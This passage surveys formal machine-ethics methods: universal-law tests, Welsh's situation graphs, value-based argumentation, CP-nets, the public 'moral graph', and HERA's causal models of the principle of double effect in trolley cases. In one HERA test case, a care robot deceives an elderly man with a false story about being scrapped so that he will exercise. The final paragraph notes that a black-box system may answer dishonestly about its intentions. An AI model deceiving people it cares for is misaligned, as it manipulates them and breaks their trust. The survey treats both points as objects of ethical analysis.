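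Olson gives a similar proof against murdering a rival for a job. If everyone did this, somebody who wanted the same job would murder Karli, so she would not hold it securely. Never helping anyone, in order to have more leisure, fails for a different reason. Karli has to be alive to will anything, and nobody stays alive without some help from others. Olson can thus separate strict duties, such as not making false promises, from looser ones, such as helping somebody at some time. He also finds it permissible for a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save their life, because cutting still works when every surgeon does it. This result doesn't require adding an exception for surgery to a rule against harm.

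The result depends more on the background facts than this suggests. Taken literally, the third fact in the promise case means that a single false promise anywhere destroys all belief in promises to repay. In a world with one liar, no promise would bring in money, and the same reasoning would forbid an honest promise as well. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that FULL can express "all" and "some" but not "most" or "few". He plans to add such quantifiers. FULL also defines willing and causing only through rules of inference, without a semantics, so a model finder cannot yet test those rules for consistency the way one did for Gewirth's premises.

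Describing the maxim is a harder problem. Olson notes that Karli's murder of Jan can also truthfully be described as the destruction of a collection of cells, and that the test might permit it under this description. FULL takes the description as given. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgement, so a programmer who leaves the moral rules out of the axioms may have to put the same judgement into the wording of the maxim.

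## Graphs of situations, values and preferences

The philosopher Sean Welsh deliberately makes moral reasoning depend mostly on the description of the case. In an extended abstract in the conference proceedings *Machine Ethics and Machine Law* (Jagiellonian University, 2016), he argues that a program with a detailed enough graph of the facts can decide hard cases using ordinary first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some" and relations between things), without a special operator for obligation.

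### Welsh's graphs

Welsh (2019), in *Exploratory moral code*, his doctoral thesis, holds that moral reasoning requires at least classification, causation and evaluation. A designer can draw each of these as a directed acyclic graph and convert it into statements that a computer can process. The conference abstract also includes a graph for planning, which makes four kinds of arrow:

- **Transition:** from a state, through an act, to the state that results. The program uses these arrows to find out which acts are open to it.
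- **Causation:** from a cause to its effect. These arrows determine what is reasonably foreseeable.
- **Classification:** from a thing to the class it belongs to, as when breaking a door counts as wilful damage.
- **Evaluation:** from a reason to its weight, which Welsh calls its moral force.

Welsh uses conceptual graphs, a notation with one kind of node for things and another for the relations between them. To represent a robot breaking a door, a designer draws nodes for the robot, the breaking and the door. A relation node marked "agent" links the breaking to the robot, and another marked "object" links it to the door. The drawing translates directly into a formula: there is a breaking and a door, the robot does the breaking, and the door undergoes it.

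The condition of a norm is a smaller graph of the same kind, such as "some agent does some act of damage". The norm applies if the program finds a place in the facts where this pattern fits. The program follows the classification arrows as it searches, so it can match breaking a door to an act of damage.

Welsh writes a deontic status as a relation between an agent and an act, for example Forbidden(robot, break the door), rather than as an operator on a whole statement. In his logic, "obligatory" and "forbidden" are relations like "owns" or "is next to", so both can hold of the same act without a contradiction. The drawback is that nothing follows from them automatically, so even the principle that obligatory acts are permitted needs a separate rule.

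The thesis calls the resulting norms *reactive duties* and compares them to Ross's prima facie duties. Each takes effect when the facts match its condition, regardless of which other duties are in effect.

### The burning house

One of Welsh's examples is a rescue from a burning house, for which the rescuer has to trespass and smash a window or break a door. Suppose that a robot is standing outside, the door is locked, one person is inside and the fire brigade is twenty minutes away. The procedure would then run like this:

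1. In the transition graph, "break the door" leads to a state where the robot can carry the person out. "Wait" leads to a state where the fire has reached them.
2. The causal graph links the fire to smoke and the smoke to death, so the death is a foreseeable result of waiting. It also links breaking the door to a repair bill.
3. In the classification graph, breaking the door is wilful damage and saving the person is a rescue.
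4. Two reactive duties apply. One has the form "for every act a, if a is wilful damage, then Forbidden(robot, a)". The other makes any act obligatory that a rescue requires. Breaking the door is therefore both forbidden and obligatory.
5. The program compares the goals behind the two duties. Preserving life is a greater goal than protecting property or privacy, so the robot breaks the door.

Standard deontic logic would have produced a contradiction at step 4, but Welsh's program continues to a separate calculation, which ranks one outcome as better than another.

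Welsh calls the basis of this ranking *tiered utility*. It combines moral force, which is a rough estimate of how much good or harm is at stake, with lexical priority, an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. A consideration with lexical priority over another comes first however large the other is, much as "az" comes before "ba" in a dictionary. Welsh sorts people's interests into six tiers: fairness, autonomy, basic physical needs, basic social needs, exploration and wants.

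In the burning house case, the robot's decision depends on how the designer sorts values into tiers. The person's life is a basic physical need, so if the designer classifies the owner's privacy as a want, the robot goes in. But a designer could reasonably classify control over one's own home as a form of autonomy, which Welsh lists before basic physical needs. If the tiers ranked strictly in that order, the robot would respect the locked door and let the person die. The designer could avoid this by letting moral force override the tiers in extreme cases, but then the priority would no longer be lexical.

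### A ranking outside the logic

Welsh states that the "is better than" ordering lies outside the logic. This makes the system modular, like Berreby and colleagues' framework, but it also limits what a proof can establish. A theorem prover can confirm that both duties apply in the burning house, but it can't confirm that life outranks property, because the logic contains no axiom ranking them. A trace of the program's reasoning would end with the statement that one outcome ranks higher. The reason for that ranking would have to be found in Welsh's moral theory, outside the program.

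That theory is a hybrid that Welsh calls triple theory ++, after Derek Parfit's attempt to combine consequentialist, Kantian and contractualist ethics. The consequentialist part contributes moral force. The Kantian part contributes the universal law test and the ban on treating people merely as means, and the contractualist part contributes the test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle.

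Welsh developed the theory using a method from software engineering called test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then writes code until it passes them. His tests come in increasing order of difficulty. Some check whether the robot recognises the things its symbols stand for, and others check a single norm. The hardest are "reasonable person tests", in which several rules clash. These include trolley problems, in which the agent can save several people by sacrificing one. Passing a test shows competence only in that test's domain, so a robot that behaves well in a bar may behave badly in a hospital.

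The Jagiellonian University abstract describes the hybrid theory as the output of this process. Welsh claims only tentative support for the theory, and he is right to be cautious, because he chose the verdicts that count as passes and then built a ranking that produces them. Better evidence would come from cases he had not seen when he settled on the six tiers.

He also used the method to formalise disagreement. Where cultures differ about right and wrong, he wrote out both versions and compared them, and he did the same for agents who make the wrong decision because they are morally defective. The comparison shows where in the graphs two cultures disagree, but not which one is correct.

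### The ant and the grasshopper

In Welsh's system the norms apply first, and the ranking settles clashes between them. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, want machines to be able to set the norms aside altogether when necessary. Their example is a park with bollards that keep vehicles out. The bollards make the park safer, but when somebody has a heart attack in the middle of it, they defeat the norm's purpose by keeping out the ambulance.

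Designers usually build norms into software agents either by making the forbidden action impossible, as bollards do, or by adding rules, often with penalties. Bench-Capon and Modgil object that neither method copes with situations the designer did not foresee. Penalties may even make matters worse because they also discourage justified violations.

Their alternative is a directed graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are joint actions, each made up of one action by every agent involved. The designer labels each arrow with the values it promotes or demotes. A promoted value gives an agent an argument for taking part in the joint action, and a demoted value gives one against. The agent chooses between these arguments using an ordering of the values, which Bench-Capon and Modgil call an *audience*.

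They illustrate this with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. The ant works all summer while the grasshopper sings and plays. In winter the ant has food and the grasshopper has none, so she asks him for help. In this state the ant can give or refuse, and if he refuses she starves. In the fable he refuses. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, which fits the same graph, the father makes the opposite choice and feeds the son who wasted his inheritance.

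A designer who wanted to enforce the moral of the fable could simply delete the arrow for giving. With values on the arrows, both options remain and the ant has to choose. Bench-Capon and Modgil show that the result depends on what the labels are:

| How the designer describes the choice | Value on the side of giving | Value on the side of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meal for someone who is starving | The grasshopper's life | The ant's pleasure | Give |
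| A response to someone who chose not to work | Compassion | Justice | Either, depending on the audience |
| Payment to a singer who entertained the ant | Justice | The ant's pleasure | Give |
| The same debt after a failed harvest, with food for only one | Justice | The ant's life | Either, depending on the audience |

The first result depends on restricting which audiences are morally acceptable. An agent may not rank its own lesser values above more important values of others, so the ant's pleasure cannot come before the grasshopper's life. Refusing is easier to defend on the second description. A society that depends on summer work may need to penalise those who don't do it, and the ant may even have a duty to refuse.

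In the third description, the grasshopper's singing was a service, so the ant owes her food. Since one singer can entertain a whole colony, each ant has to contribute only a little. The designer has changed only the description of the singing, not any physical event in the story, but an ant that puts justice first must now give food instead of refusing it. Olson had the same difficulty with maxims, but it is more serious here because the labels are the only moral information in the graph.

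The fourth case is a real dilemma. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that an ant could justify breaking the agreement, and they quote Thomas Aquinas, who thought that a person in urgent need may lawfully take another's property. An ant that preferred death to dishonour could also justify keeping it. They don't try to remove this kind of disagreement, and suggest that some diversity among agents may be useful because different agents could then fill different social roles.

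### Driving on the wrong side of the road

Bench-Capon and Modgil's second example is the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which almost every driver breaks to pass parked cars, roadworks or cyclists. Each state in this graph records whether there is an obstacle and whether it is moving, whether a vehicle is coming the other way and can stop, whether the agent's own car can stop, and whether there has been a collision. The values are the progress and safety of each driver and the safety of pedestrians.

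Suppose that a parked car blocks the lane, and that the agent and the oncoming driver can each continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement. This gives 25 joint actions. The agent obeys the rule in the 15 where it continues, slows down or stops, and breaks it in the other ten. If the agent continues, it hits the parked car. Stopping is safe but leaves it stuck. Changing lane lets the agent make progress safely if the oncoming driver stops, but risks a head-on crash if the driver continues.

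The agent controls only half of each joint action, so it can't identify the right choice from the labels unless it can also predict what the other driver will do. A complete system would therefore need a forecast as well as a graph and an audience, much as the utilitarian program Jeremy needed a forecast from its user.

Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest court decisions and stories as sources for the ordering of values. Judges in hard cases often put one value before another, and programs can search for the ordering that best explains a set of cases. Fables and parables are even more convenient because their authors wrote them to recommend an ordering, with sharp choices and an obvious moral. Bench-Capon and Modgil reject data mining for this purpose because they are interested in the exceptional cases where an agent should break a rule, and data mining finds the rules that most cases follow.

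This proposal limits the designer's influence but does not remove it. The fable and the parable support opposite choices in the same graph, so somebody has to decide which stories to include, or which differences between them matter. For example, the prodigal son repents, but the designer would have to add repentance to the description of the states before an agent could consider it. Court decisions raise a similar problem because a legal ordering reflects the values of the society that made the law. Victorian courts, for instance, transported people to penal colonies for stealing food.

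### Preferences that depend on other choices

A *CP-net* (conditional preference network) is a graph of the ranking of values itself, which the graphs so far omit. Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed CP-nets to store preferences of the form "other things being equal, I prefer this to that". Each node is a variable, such as whether to go somewhere, and has a small table listing the preferences. An arrow from one variable to another means that the preference about the second depends on the value of the first.

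A CP-net can represent Jones's duties in Chisholm's paradox with two variables, whether he goes to help his neighbours and whether he tells them he is coming. An arrow runs from going to telling.

| Variable | Condition | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going | None | Go | Stay at home |
| Telling | He goes | Tell | Say nothing |
| Telling | He stays at home | Say nothing | Tell |

A program can rank whole outcomes by changing one variable at a time. Going after announcing the visit is better than going unannounced. Going unannounced is better than staying at home without having announced a visit, since the only change is whether one goes. Staying at home without having announced a visit is better than staying at home after announcing one. These three preferences rank all four outcomes without contradiction.

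In system E, by contrast, going without telling anyone ranked below staying at home in silence. The CP-net rules this out because it ranks going above staying whether or not Jones tells anyone. A designer could make the preference about going depend on telling, but the preference about telling already depends on going, so the graph would contain a cycle. The net would also no longer rank the best outcome above staying at home in silence, since no chain of single improvements connects the two.

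The main advantage of CP-nets is that they are compact. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many for a person to rank. If no variable depends on more than two others, the CP-net's tables need at most 40 rows in total.

In 2018, Andrea Loreggia and colleagues proposed using CP-nets to compare what a person wants with what is ethical. One net represents the person's preferences and another the ethical priorities. The distance between the two nets depends on how many pairs of outcomes they rank in opposite ways, with a smaller penalty when only one net ranks a pair.

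Suppose Jones would always rather stay at home but otherwise agrees with the ethical net. From best to worst, he then ranks the options as staying in silence, staying after promising to come, going and telling, and going unannounced. He reverses four of the net's six pairs, so his distance from it is 0.67. A second man agrees that going is better but would always rather say nothing. He reverses one pair and leaves one unranked. If an unranked pair counts as half, his distance is 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25. A disagreement about going adds more to the distance because going comes first in the net.

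If the distance is below a threshold, the person may follow their own preferences. If not, they go down their own list until they reach an option close enough to the ethically best one. The result can depend on how closeness is measured. If Jones has to choose an option no more than one place below the top of the ethical ranking, he will go and tell his neighbours. If he only has to match the best option in all but one variable, he can promise to come and then stay at home, which is the worst of the four outcomes but differs from the best only in whether he goes.

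Another weakness of counting pairs is that every reversal counts the same. A person who is wrong about a matter of life and death could score closer to the ethical net than someone who is wrong about several trivial matters. The method also needs an existing ethical net, which a designer or some authority still has to write.

### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let the public supply the ranking. They wanted a structure that could guide a language model's answers and were dissatisfied with lists of general principles. An earlier public consultation had produced principles such as "The AI should be fun", which are hard to apply to any particular answer.

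A *moral graph* has values as its nodes. An arrow from one value to another means that participants judged the second to be wiser in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The same two values could be related differently in another context.

Klingefjord and colleagues, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, define values narrowly, as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it expresses something the person cares about beyond the choice itself. Each value is written as a card listing what a person pays attention to when choosing by it. "Honesty" becomes several cards, including one about matching one's claims to the evidence and another about phrasing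 things so that the listener will not misunderstand.

One value is wiser than another, in their sense, if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second in that context. This may be because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else that matters.

They tested the process on 500 Americans, a sample representative in age, sex and political affiliation:

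1. Each participant picked one of three questions that somebody might ask a chatbot. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old would not do his homework, and one asked what weapons the rioters of January 6 had used.
2. The language model GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant offered a slogan, it could ask what good the slogan was meant to protect, when they had lived by that value themselves, or whom they admired for it.
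3. GPT-4 wrote a values card from the interview, and the participant edited it until they were satisfied. The researchers' software then merged duplicate cards.
4. GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser.
5. Where a majority agreed that the person had, the software added an arrow to the graph.

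To find the best values for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. It gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it. If some people judge A wiser than B, and others judge D wiser than A, the support for A also raises D's score. This assumes that "wiser than" carries over from one pair to the next, and the study has evidence for only one such step.

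### How far the results go

The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a values card, including some who had begun with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". The finished graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle, which the researchers left out of the ranking. Klingefjord and colleagues take the near absence of cycles as a sign that people largely agree about which values are wiser, even on divisive questions.

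The graph is too sparse to show that. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, so 100 arrows could cover fewer than 3% of them, and a cycle can only appear if participants have judged every pair along it. The stories may also have produced some of the agreement. GPT-4 wrote them so that each change of values would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by having GPT-4 also write a story for the opposite change and showing it to a different group. If both groups said that the person had become wiser, that would be evidence that the arrows reflect how persuasive the stories are rather than which values are wiser.

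About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had been placed fairly when they saw it beside wiser and less wise neighbouring values. On every question relevant to legitimacy, participants also rated the process above one in which people submit statements and vote on them. These are good results for a public consultation, but they measure whether people accept the outcome rather than whether the winning values are right.

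Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the values of participants with relevant expertise would rank highest. They found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in 22% of the conversations. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is an encouraging sign that the graph can recognise expertise that a poll would miss, although the evidence comes from one value on one question.

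The evidence that values carry over to new situations is weaker. Participants chose cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). But the software had already selected the cards for their similarity to the participant's own value, so the cards from other questions were the ones most likely to fit.

Klingefjord and colleagues list further limits. All the participants were American, and the process might work differently in Nigeria or China. Participants also described what they would consider when giving an answer, but the best values for a machine might be different, for instance in therapy. And some conflicts are about who wins and who loses, so no wiser value can reconcile the two sides. The researchers expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph and suggest handling them by voting or by giving people separate models.

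A more basic limit is that the graph contains no options. People who disagree about whether abortion is permissible may well agree on how to talk to a frightened girl who is considering one, and the moral graph records that agreement. This may be what matters most for a chatbot, but it does not settle whether abortion is permissible. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, so its effect on a model's answers was unknown.

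### Who supplies the description and who supplies the ranking

Some of these structures describe a situation, and others rank what matters in it:

| Structure | What it does | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh's transition, causal and classification graphs | Describe the situation | The designer |
| Welsh's evaluations and tiers | Rank interests | The designer, drawing on philosophy and psychology |
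| Bench-Capon and Modgil's transition graph | Describes the situation and labels the values at stake | The designer |
| Bench-Capon and Modgil's audience | Ranks values | Court decisions and stories, which the designer selects |
| CP-net of preferences | Ranks outcomes | The person whose preferences they are |
| Ethical CP-net | Ranks outcomes | The designer or an authority |
| Moral graph | Ranks values in a context | Members of the public, with cards and stories written by GPT-4 |

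A designer could try to combine a moral graph with a transition graph, for example by using the moral graph as the audience. The public would then rank the values while the designer described the facts. But the two graphs describe values differently. The arrows in the ant's graph have labels such as "justice" and "life", while a values card lists what someone pays attention to in a conversation. Somebody would have to decide which cards correspond to which labels. Changing a label can reverse the verdict, as in the example of the ant and the grasshopper, so that person would have at least as much influence as the 500 people who ranked the values.

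## Causal graphs and the principle of double effect

Under the principle of double effect, a harm may be permissible as a side effect of pursuing a good end but not as the means to it. A program that applies the principle needs data on how the harm and the good are connected, which a list of each option's good and bad results does not provide. Welsh's causal graphs show which results of an act are foreseeable. Applying double effect requires a graph that also shows whether the good result would have come about without the bad one.

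Two trolley cases are the usual test of the principle of double effect. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Each act kills one person and saves five, but many people who would throw the switch would not push the man.

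### Causal agency models

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agent"), a software library that judges a robot's options by several ethical principles. HERA encodes an ethical task as a *causal agency model*, a directed acyclic graph whose variables are all either true or false. The switch case looks like this:

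| Part of the model | In the switch case |
|---|---|
| Actions (each option makes exactly one true) | throw; refrain |
| Consequences | one dies; five die |
| Mechanisms (one equation for each consequence) | one dies := throw; five die := not throw |
| Utilities | one dies −1, one lives +1, five die −5, five live +5 |
| Intentions (a set for each action) | in throwing: that the five live |

The sign := means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. Since the graph has no cycles, the program can work out the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on the action. Throwing the switch has a total utility of −1 + 5 = 4, and refraining has 1 − 5 = −4. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes Juno, a reimplementation of HERA whose models also contain background facts, which hold whatever the agent does, such as that there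 is a fire.

An *intervention* sets a variable to true or false, overriding the variable's own equation. The program then recomputes everything that depends on that variable and leaves the rest of the model, including the chosen action, unchanged. X is a *but-for cause* of Y if both are actually true and an intervention that makes X false also makes Y false.

In the switch case, throwing the switch is a but-for cause of both the one death and the rescue of the five, but the death is not a but-for cause of the rescue. If the program sets "one dies" to false and leaves the switch thrown, the five still live, because the equation for their survival contains only the switch as a variable.

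### Five conditions

Martin Mose Bentzen showed in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas* (2016) how to determine whether double effect permits an action by checking whether a certain formula is true. In HERA, an action must meet all five conditions to be permitted.

The footbridge case instead needs the mechanisms "man dies := push" and "five die := not (man dies)". In the table, u(x) is the utility of x, I(a) is the set of things the agent intends in doing action a, and x ⇝ y means that x is a but-for cause of y. An action's direct consequences are the ones it is a but-for cause of.

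| Condition | Formula | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The act itself is not bad | u(a) ≥ 0 | Met | Met, if pushing as such scores 0 |
| 2. The agent intends nothing bad | u(c) ≥ 0 for every c in I(a) | Met | Met |
| 3. The agent intends something good | u(c) > 0 for some c in I(a) | Met | Met |
| 4. Nothing bad is a means to something good | there are no c and d with u(c) < 0, u(d) > 0 and c ⇝ d | Met | **Violated** |
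| 5. The good outweighs the bad | the utilities of a's direct consequences add up to more than 0 | Met (+4) | Met (+4) |

Condition 4 distinguishes pushing the man from throwing the switch. If the program sets "man dies" to false while the push stays true, nothing stops the trolley and the five die. The man's death is therefore a but-for cause of the rescue, so the push is forbidden even though it has the same total as throwing the switch.

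*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) models both cases and reaches these verdicts, but it also assigns pushing itself a utility of −1. The push therefore violates condition 1 as well, so the program can report two reasons against it, one of which is just the designer's opinion of pushing. The paper also compares double effect with other principles. Utilitarianism permits both acts and forbids doing nothing. A principle of never causing harm forbids both acts. A rule based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm, permits no option in either case.

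HERA's prototype robot, IMMANUEL, can state which condition an action violates. This meets James Moor's demand for justifications, because the violated condition is what produced the verdict.

HERA can also represent uncertainty about what is good. In a puzzle called Cake or Death, a robot doesn't know whether baking a cake is good or whether killing three people is good. It starts with four models, one for each combination of answers, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and that the reverse holds for condemnation. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to utilitarianism permitting baking and 0.2 to utilitarianism permitting killing. A robot could learn its utilities this way, but the designer still has to supply the causal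 graph and the intentions.

### Where the designer puts the harm

One of HERA's test cases is a care robot that is trying to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him, falsely, that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The false belief (−1) motivates him, he exercises, and he becomes healthy (+5). The lie violates condition 4 because the false belief is one of the steps that lead to his health. If the designer assigns the −1 to the act of lying instead, the lie is still impermissible, but because it violates condition 1.

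Dennis and Fisher report a case from their own work in which the same sort of choice led to a bad verdict. They modelled a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people if a fire broke out in the dark. Having the lights on scored −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe scored +10. The lights let people see, which let them leave and so reach safety. The lights were therefore a bad means to a good end, and Juno ruled out the evacuation. Condition 4 ignores the size of the scores, so a slightly negative effect anywhere along the chain can forbid a rescue.

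Dennis and Fisher disagreed at first on how to handle this. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights themselves then score 0, nothing depends on the electricity, and condition 4 is no longer an obstacle.

This repair also undoes the footbridge verdict. A designer can split "man dies" in the same way:

- body on the track := push
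- man dies := body on the track
- five die := not (body on the track)

If the program now sets "man dies" to false, the body still stops the trolley, so the death has become a side effect and double effect permits the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists among the criticisms of the principle. The problem is how close a harm must be to the agent's means to count as part of them. HERA and Juno have no rule for when to split a variable, so the designer has to decide before the program runs. A designer who wants the house to evacuate and the man to stay on the bridge needs a reason from outside the causal formalism for splitting one variable and not the other.

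Dennis and Fisher conclude that it is not enough for the people affected to approve the values in a model, since many would have approved this one without noticing the problem. They recommend also checking particular scenarios, for example by verifying that the house evacuates in every fire, regardless of the other background facts.

### When either of two causes would be enough

Suppose the bystander pushes two men off the bridge, and either body would stop the trolley. The mechanisms are "first man dies := push", "second man dies := push" and "five live := first man dies or second man dies". The total is −2 + 5 = 3.

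If the program sets either man's death to false, the other man still stops the trolley. Neither death is therefore a but-for cause of the rescue, so condition 4 is met. If the act of pushing itself scores 0, the principle of double effect permits pushing two men but forbids pushing one.

Cases like this, in which more than one factor would have been sufficient for the result, are called *overdetermined*. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) acknowledge that but-for causation can't handle them. In their example, an agent shoots somebody who is already dying of poison. The victim would have died anyway, so the shot is not a but-for cause of the death.

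HERA's original test cases include a milder example. An overloaded boat is about to sink, and the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest one overboard. He would drown with the others if the boat sank, so throwing him out is not a but-for cause of his death. Lindner and colleagues use this to explain why double effect permits the act. But the act would meet condition 4 under any definition of cause, because the boat stays afloat due to his absence and no other variable in their model depends on his death.

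The 2019 work on plans partly solves this problem. Suppose a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so someone can see an object. Removing either light makes no difference, but removing both does. Lindner and colleagues therefore count a fact as a means if deleting it from the effects of some set of the plan's actions makes the goal fail. The program has to try many sets, which takes a lot of computation for longer plans. Deleting the fact everywhere at once would be simpler but can give the wrong answer. For example, if a plan presses a toggle switch twice, removing both presses doesn't change whether the light ends up on, but removing one does.

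This definition works for the lamp and the candle because both produce the same fact, that the room is lit. The deaths of two men are two different facts, and the test deletes only one fact at a time, so pushing two men still passes the test unless the designer uses a single variable such as "somebody is on the track".

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more general definition of an *actual cause*. Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, sets out a version in which X is an actual cause of Y if three conditions hold:

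1. X and Y both happened.
2. There is some setting of other variables under which Y would not have happened without X. Under the same setting, Y still happens if X does, even if any of the remaining variables are put back to their actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the footbridge case with two men, the program can test a setting in which the second man stayed on the bridge. The rescue then happens if the first man is on the track and fails if he is not. His death is therefore an actual cause of the rescue, and the same argument applies to the second man's death. Replacing ⇝ in condition 4 with this relation correctly forbids pushing two men as well. Throwing the switch remains permitted, because the rescue does not depend on the one person's death under any setting. The new definition also makes the crew's act an actual cause of the big passenger's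 death, which seems more accurate than saying that they did not cause it.

Herlau uses the definition to assign blame in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In one example, an agent gets 10 points for camping in a safe place and 20 for camping in an easier but unsafe place, where its fire will burn down the forest. The agent loses 100 points if the forest burns, and a pyromaniac will burn it down in any case. An ordinary learner therefore gets −90 for the safe place and −80 for the unsafe one, so it chooses the unsafe one. Herlau's method subtracts the 100 points only if the agent's own action was an actual cause of the fire and the agent could have influenced the outcome. Camping safely then gives 10 points and camping unsafely gives −80, so the agent learns to camp safely.

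The Paris group that built the answer set programs for the medical case takes another approach. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue that most ethical programs oversimplify causation. Some include the death in the definition of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it much like shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track in the meantime, such a program would attribute the death to the person at the lever.

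Sarmiento and colleagues instead formalise the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test. Under this test, a fact is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. They define the test for an action language, a notation for describing how events change the world over time, and prove that their translation into answer set programming is correct.

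In their example, a village takes its drinking water from a polluted lake. One factory makes loudspeakers and another makes life-saving medicines, and the waste from either is enough to make the water untreatable. If both start production at the same time, both cause the harm. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it alone is the cause, because the village has already lost its water when the other factory's waste arrives. A single equation such as "no water := loudspeakers or medicines" cannot distinguish these cases because it leaves out the order of events. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) has since defined cause in another logic of action, the situation calculus, and names robot programming as a possible application.

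### Using people merely as means

Kant's second formula of the categorical imperative tells us to treat people never merely as a means but always also as an end. It is a different test from the universal law formula that Olson encoded, and Lindner and Bentzen were able to express it with HERA's causal graphs. They replaced the utilities with a list of the people whom each action or consequence affects, for better or worse, and gave each action a set of goals. The rule then has three parts:

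- The action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects them for the better and none affects them for the worse.
- The action treats a person as a means if it affects them, either directly or through something it causes, and whatever affects them is a but-for cause of one of its goals.
- The action is permitted if it treats everyone whom it treats as a means as an end too.

Throwing the switch is permitted because the death of the person on the side track contributes nothing to the goal. Pushing the man is forbidden because his death brings about the goal and he gains nothing from it. Lindner and Bentzen also offer a broader reading, under which an action treats everyone it directly affects as a means, so throwing the switch is forbidden too. They leave the choice of reading to the designer.

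Kant's rule permits some actions that double effect forbids and forbids some that it permits. Amputating Bob's leg to save his life harms him as a means, which double effect strictly forbids. Kant's rule permits it because Bob himself benefits from the goal. Now suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice pleased. Double effect permits the gift because nobody is harmed, but Kant's rule forbids it because Bob uses Alice's pleasure without having it as a goal. If he adds her pleasure to his goals, the gift becomes permitted. Lindner and Bentzen note that this requirement is demanding, since a taxi passenger, for example, must have the driver's earnings among their goals.

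Pushing two men off the bridge is forbidden if the designer records that the push itself affects them, because the push is a but-for cause of the rescue even though neither death is. But throwing the switch is also forbidden if the designer records that the throw itself affects the person on the side track. The verdict again depends on whether the designer assigns the harm to the act or to its consequence.

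The rule does not require anyone to help a drowning stranger, because a person who walks past is not using the stranger. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a principle for what Kant called wide duties. It requires the agent to choose, among the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. This principle counts people but ignores how much is at stake for them. In Ross's case, helping the injured stranger and keeping the appointment with the friend each benefit one person, so the agent could choose either. Lindner and Bentzen also say they cannot handle Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents, since being lazy and becoming an artist both benefit him.

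### Representing intentions

A HERA designer lists what the agent intends. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) instead uses a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends at a given time. In its trolley simulations, the agent knows what situation it is in and believes, correctly, that it ought to save the people on the main track. The prover derives from this that the agent intends to save them.

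Their conditions are otherwise close to HERA's, but the net benefit has to exceed a chosen threshold. They also state a condition that the agent would rather not have to act at all, but leave it out of the formal version because it needs a difficult kind of counterfactual reasoning. Their simulations have two people on the main track instead of five. The program permits the switch and forbids the push, and the two cases differ only in whether they meet the condition about means.

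Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether a harm is a means by removing things instead of changing facts. To find out whether the man's death is a means, the prover deletes every formula that mentions him and checks whether the others are still saved. This avoids the problem of closeness, because deleting the man removes his body along with his death. It does not help when the bystander pushes two men, since deleting one leaves the other. The test can also be too strict. If a doctor sends a nurse to pull a child out of the road and the nurse bruises a hand on the kerb, the bruise counts as a means to the rescue, because without the nurse there is no rescue. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect".

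They argue that a program can't always infer intentions from utilities. For example, two self-driving cars might each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs, only the other complies with double effect. Verifying a system therefore requires access to its intentions and prohibitions. If the system is a black box, one can only ask it, and it may not answer honestly.

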